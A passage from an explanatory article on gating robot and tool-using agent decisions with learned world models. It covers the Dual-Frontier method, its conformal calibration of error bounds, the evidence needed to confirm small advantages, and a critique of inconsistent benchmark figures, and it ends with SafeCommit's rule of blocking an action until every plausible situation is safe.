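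The researchers checked this assumption in simulation, where they could work out what would have happened in cases the robot never tried. It was least accurate for the weakest drone model, which most needed a gate. Within a cell, the untried cases failed more often than the tried ones by an average of 10 percentage points for that model, 5 points for the medium one and 1 point for the strongest. In the worst cell, the gap was 21 points.

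A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. Even the most selective settings left about 15 to 17 per cent of the weak model's allowed predictions wrong, so a hidden gap of 5 points was enough to push the error rate above the 20 per cent target. Subtracting each cell's measured gap from its credit cut the share of predictions the drone could use from 27 to 8 per cent, but the newly refused predictions had failed no more often than those still allowed.

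Smaller cells contain more similar cases but fewer results. After 60 flights, only six or seven of the 39 cells in the drone's record had the 25 settled predictions a cell needs to be judged on its own. Most credit therefore came from wider groups, where the assumption is harder to defend.

### Planner or world model

A settled prediction shows whether the world model was right about the action the robot took. It doesn't show why the robot failed at its task, since the planner may have overlooked a better action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, divide the loss into two parts:

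*A = best possible return − return of the same planner with a perfect model*

*W = return of the same planner with a perfect model − return with the actual model*

The total loss is the sum of *A*, the planner's share, and *W*, the world model's share. *W* can be negative because a wrong prediction sometimes leads a limited planner to a good action by accident.

Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary experience may not reveal the split. Suppose the planner compares only pushing the cup left with pushing it right. The model predicts that both will fail, so the planner picks left by default, and the push fails. Lifting the cup would always work, but the planner never considers it.

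The robot pushes left and fails every time it tries, which could happen in either of two kitchens. In the first, pushing right would have worked, and a perfect world model would have led the planner to do it, so the whole loss is due to the world model. In the second, pushing right fails too, so a perfect model would have changed nothing, and the whole loss is due to the planner, which left out the lift. Nobody can tell from the robot's record which kitchen it is in, and a guess is right half the time at best.

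The world model correctly predicted the result of the left push in both cases, so a perfect settlement record wouldn't help either, but pushing right would. In a computer experiment with 400 pairs of worlds built on this pattern, accuracy in attributing the loss rose from 50.25 per cent to 100 per cent when the program could test the untried action often enough.

### Admitting a change

Dual-Frontier avoids the question of blame and asks whether there is enough evidence for a particular change in behaviour. It compares a candidate, such as pushing the cup, with a reference, such as going round it:

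*T = S − B − ξ*

*S* is the world model's estimate of the candidate's advantage. *B* is an upper limit on the model's error in this comparison, and *ξ* allows for *S* coming from a limited number of rollouts. The rule admits the change if *T* is positive.

Suppose *S* = 0.30 and *ξ* = 0.05. If *B* = 0.12, then *T* = 0.13 and the robot may switch to pushing. If *B* = 0.28, then *T* = −0.03. The push still looks promising, so the robot keeps the detour for now and the comparison is sent for real-world verification. If *S* were only 0.04, less than *ξ*, the advantage might be due to chance in sampling, and the proposal would be set aside. A refusal doesn't mean the change would do harm.

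More rollouts reduce *ξ* but leave *B* where it was. Reducing *B* takes evidence from outside the model.

That evidence enters through a method called conformal calibration:

1. Collect *n* past comparisons in which the true advantage is known. For a robot, this usually means running both behaviours for real.
2. For each one, calculate the model's error *e*, the absolute difference between the predicted and true advantage.
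3. Subtract a score *u* that tries to predict this error. Ensemble disagreement could serve as the score.
4. Sort the remainders from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.
5. For a new comparison, add that remainder to its own score *u* to get *B*, or use zero if the sum is negative.

With 99 past comparisons and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 95. If the 95th remainder is 0.07, a familiar push with a score of 0.05 gets *B* = 0.12, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 0.21 gets *B* = 0.28.

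Unlike ensemble disagreement, this calculation includes true results, so if all five models have the friction wrong, the remainders for cup pushes will be large. But the method tolerates a few large errors. If only four of the 99 comparisons involve cups and the model is badly wrong on all four, their remainders fill positions 96 to 99, and their size doesn't affect the 95th. The designer can prevent this by calibrating cups separately, which takes at least 19 cup comparisons at *α* = 0.05.

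The guarantee covers new comparisons drawn from the same mix as the calibration set. If *δ* is the chance that *ξ* is too small, then:

*chance that the rule admits a change that is no improvement ≤ α + δ*

This chance is measured over all proposals, so the chance among admitted ones can be higher. With *α* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 60 bad admissions on average in 1,000 proposals. If the rule admits only 100 of the 1,000, the guarantee still allows 60 of those 100 to be bad. In general, the limit on the bad share of admitted changes is (*α* + *δ*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of proposals admitted. A new world model, a new planner or a rearranged kitchen can also change the mix of proposals and require a new calibration.

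### The price of a small advantage

Small advantages are expensive to verify. Suppose the reference works half the time and the candidate works either slightly more or slightly less often, with a probability of ½ + *γ* or ½ − *γ*. A gate should admit the candidate with probability at least 1 − *δ* if it is better and at most *δ* if it is worse, where *δ* is now the error the designer accepts. Zhu and colleagues show that this takes at least:

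*n ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ) / (16γ²)*

real trials. The numerator measures how different the two required admission rates are, and equals about 2.65 for *δ* = 0.05. Telling a push that works 60 per cent of the time from one that works 40 per cent of the time needs at least 17 trials by this formula. For 51 and 49 per cent, it needs at least 1,656. Cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the evidence by a hundred.

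One set of tests can sometimes inform many decisions. In a small simulated world, a single audit of every relevant action took 664 real queries and covered 200 later comparisons, while testing each comparison separately would have taken 350,400. The saving depends on being able to try any action from any situation in a world that doesn't change, which a robot can seldom do.

The researchers also tested the gate in simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, using 11,520 proposals. Accepting every change that looked good in the world model led to harmful changes in 5.10 per cent of cases. Using the gate reduced this to 0.30 per cent. They acknowledge that the strictest version of the gate can reject every change when real evidence is scarce.

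### The tool-use results

Zhu and colleagues ran a more realistic test with language agents that call software tools, for example to look up a flight. The agent wrote a call, and the language world model Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. Each rule then determined whether the agent used the revision or its original call. The table gives success rates on three benchmarks for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. The consistency rule accepted a revision when repeated outputs from the world model agreed often enough.

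| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's call | 69.12% | 64.96% | 56.29% | 63.46% |
| Always use the revision | 22.50% | 66.73% | 63.21% | 50.81% |
| Consistency | 46.38% | 97.24% | 96.54% | 80.05% |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.12% | 98.62% | 98.11% | 91.62% |

With a different agent, Qwen3-8B, the average was 73.95 per cent without the world model, 50.66 per cent when the agent always used it and 92.03 per cent with the gate.

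These tests included no verification step, despite the slogan "verify-then-promote". When Dual-Frontier refused a revision, the program kept the agent's original call. The only outside evidence was a set of correct answers for 20 per cent of the requests, which the researchers used to calibrate *B* before testing on the other 80 per cent. The tests therefore measured how well a calibrated filter performs, but not what targeted real-world checks would add.

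Every rule judged the same revisions, but only Dual-Frontier was calibrated on the labelled requests. The consistency rule and two similar rules used thresholds fixed in advance, which the researchers could have tuned on the same 20 per cent. Because they didn't, Dual-Frontier's 11.57-point lead over the consistency rule combines the benefits of the method and of having the labels.

The paper's breakdown suggests that the calibrated part accounted for less than half of the improvement. A rule that admitted any revision with a positive *S* averaged 84.57 per cent, already above the three fixed rules. Adding *ξ* raised this to 87.31 per cent, and adding *B* as well gave the full method's 91.62 per cent. But *S* comes from the same world model that proposed the revision, so it is open to self-confirmation.

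The size of *ξ* is also puzzling. In these tests it equals √(2 ln(1/*δ*)/*L*), where *L* is the number of times the world model scores each revision on a scale from −1 to 1. With *δ* = 0.05 and fewer than six scores, *ξ* is above 1, so no revision could pass. Lowering *ξ* to 0.05 takes about 2,400 scores. A gate that uses this formula with a handful of scores should admit very few revisions, but Dual-Frontier admitted 57.59 per cent on average.

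A more serious problem is that the published figures contradict one another. On BFCL v4, always using the revision succeeded on 22.50 per cent of requests, so that is the share of revisions that were right. Dual-Frontier used the revision on 55.62 per cent of requests and kept the original call on the other 44.38 per cent. Even if it picked every correct revision and every call it kept was right, it could have succeeded on at most:

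*22.50 + 44.38 = 66.88%*

The paper reports 78.12 per cent, but the highest possible figure is below even the 69.12 per cent that the agent achieved without revisions. The Qwen3-8B figures for the same benchmark have the same problem, since the paper reports 79.38 per cent and the maximum is 68.26.

The figures for the simpler rules conflict too. On API-Bank, a rule based on the world model's confidence used 99.61 per cent of the revisions, which limits its success rate to about 67 per cent, but the reported rate is 88.58 per cent. Perhaps the success rates and the admission rates come from different runs. Whatever the cause, neither the gate's 91.62 per cent average nor its lead over the other rules is dependable evidence that it works. The mathematical results don't depend on these benchmarks.

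### Blocking an action until the possibilities agree

DreamLedger and Dual-Frontier work with estimates, so a strong enough average can outweigh a possible disaster. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses a stricter rule for agents that act on stored memories. The agent lists the situations consistent with its evidence, and a calibrated filter removes the implausible ones. An action stays blocked until it is safe in every remaining situation.

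For example, the kitchen robot's memory contains a day-old note that the blue cup is empty. Someone might have filled it with hot coffee since then. A fast push is safe only if the cup is empty, so the robot can't make one yet. The program looks for an easy, low-risk probe that could rule out hot coffee. Looking into the cup from above would show whether it is empty, but another picture from the side would not. If no probe helps, the robot waits, asks a person or gives up.

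If the filtered list contains the true situation at least 95 per cent of the time, and the agent judges safety correctly in each situation, the chance of an unsafe action is at most 5 per cent. In a simple simulator with three to six possible situations per case, an agent that acted on the most plausible one acted unsafely in 41.2 per cent of cases. Without probes, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.5 per cent of cases but completed only 44.7 per cent of tasks. With up to two probes, it completed 97.4 per cent of tasks and acted unsafely in 2.6 per cent of cases.

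Those runs always included the true situation among the initial possibilities. When Akewar and Ranjan left it out in about a tenth of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 per cent. Probes couldn't recover the missing situation, because they only distinguish between the initial possibilities.
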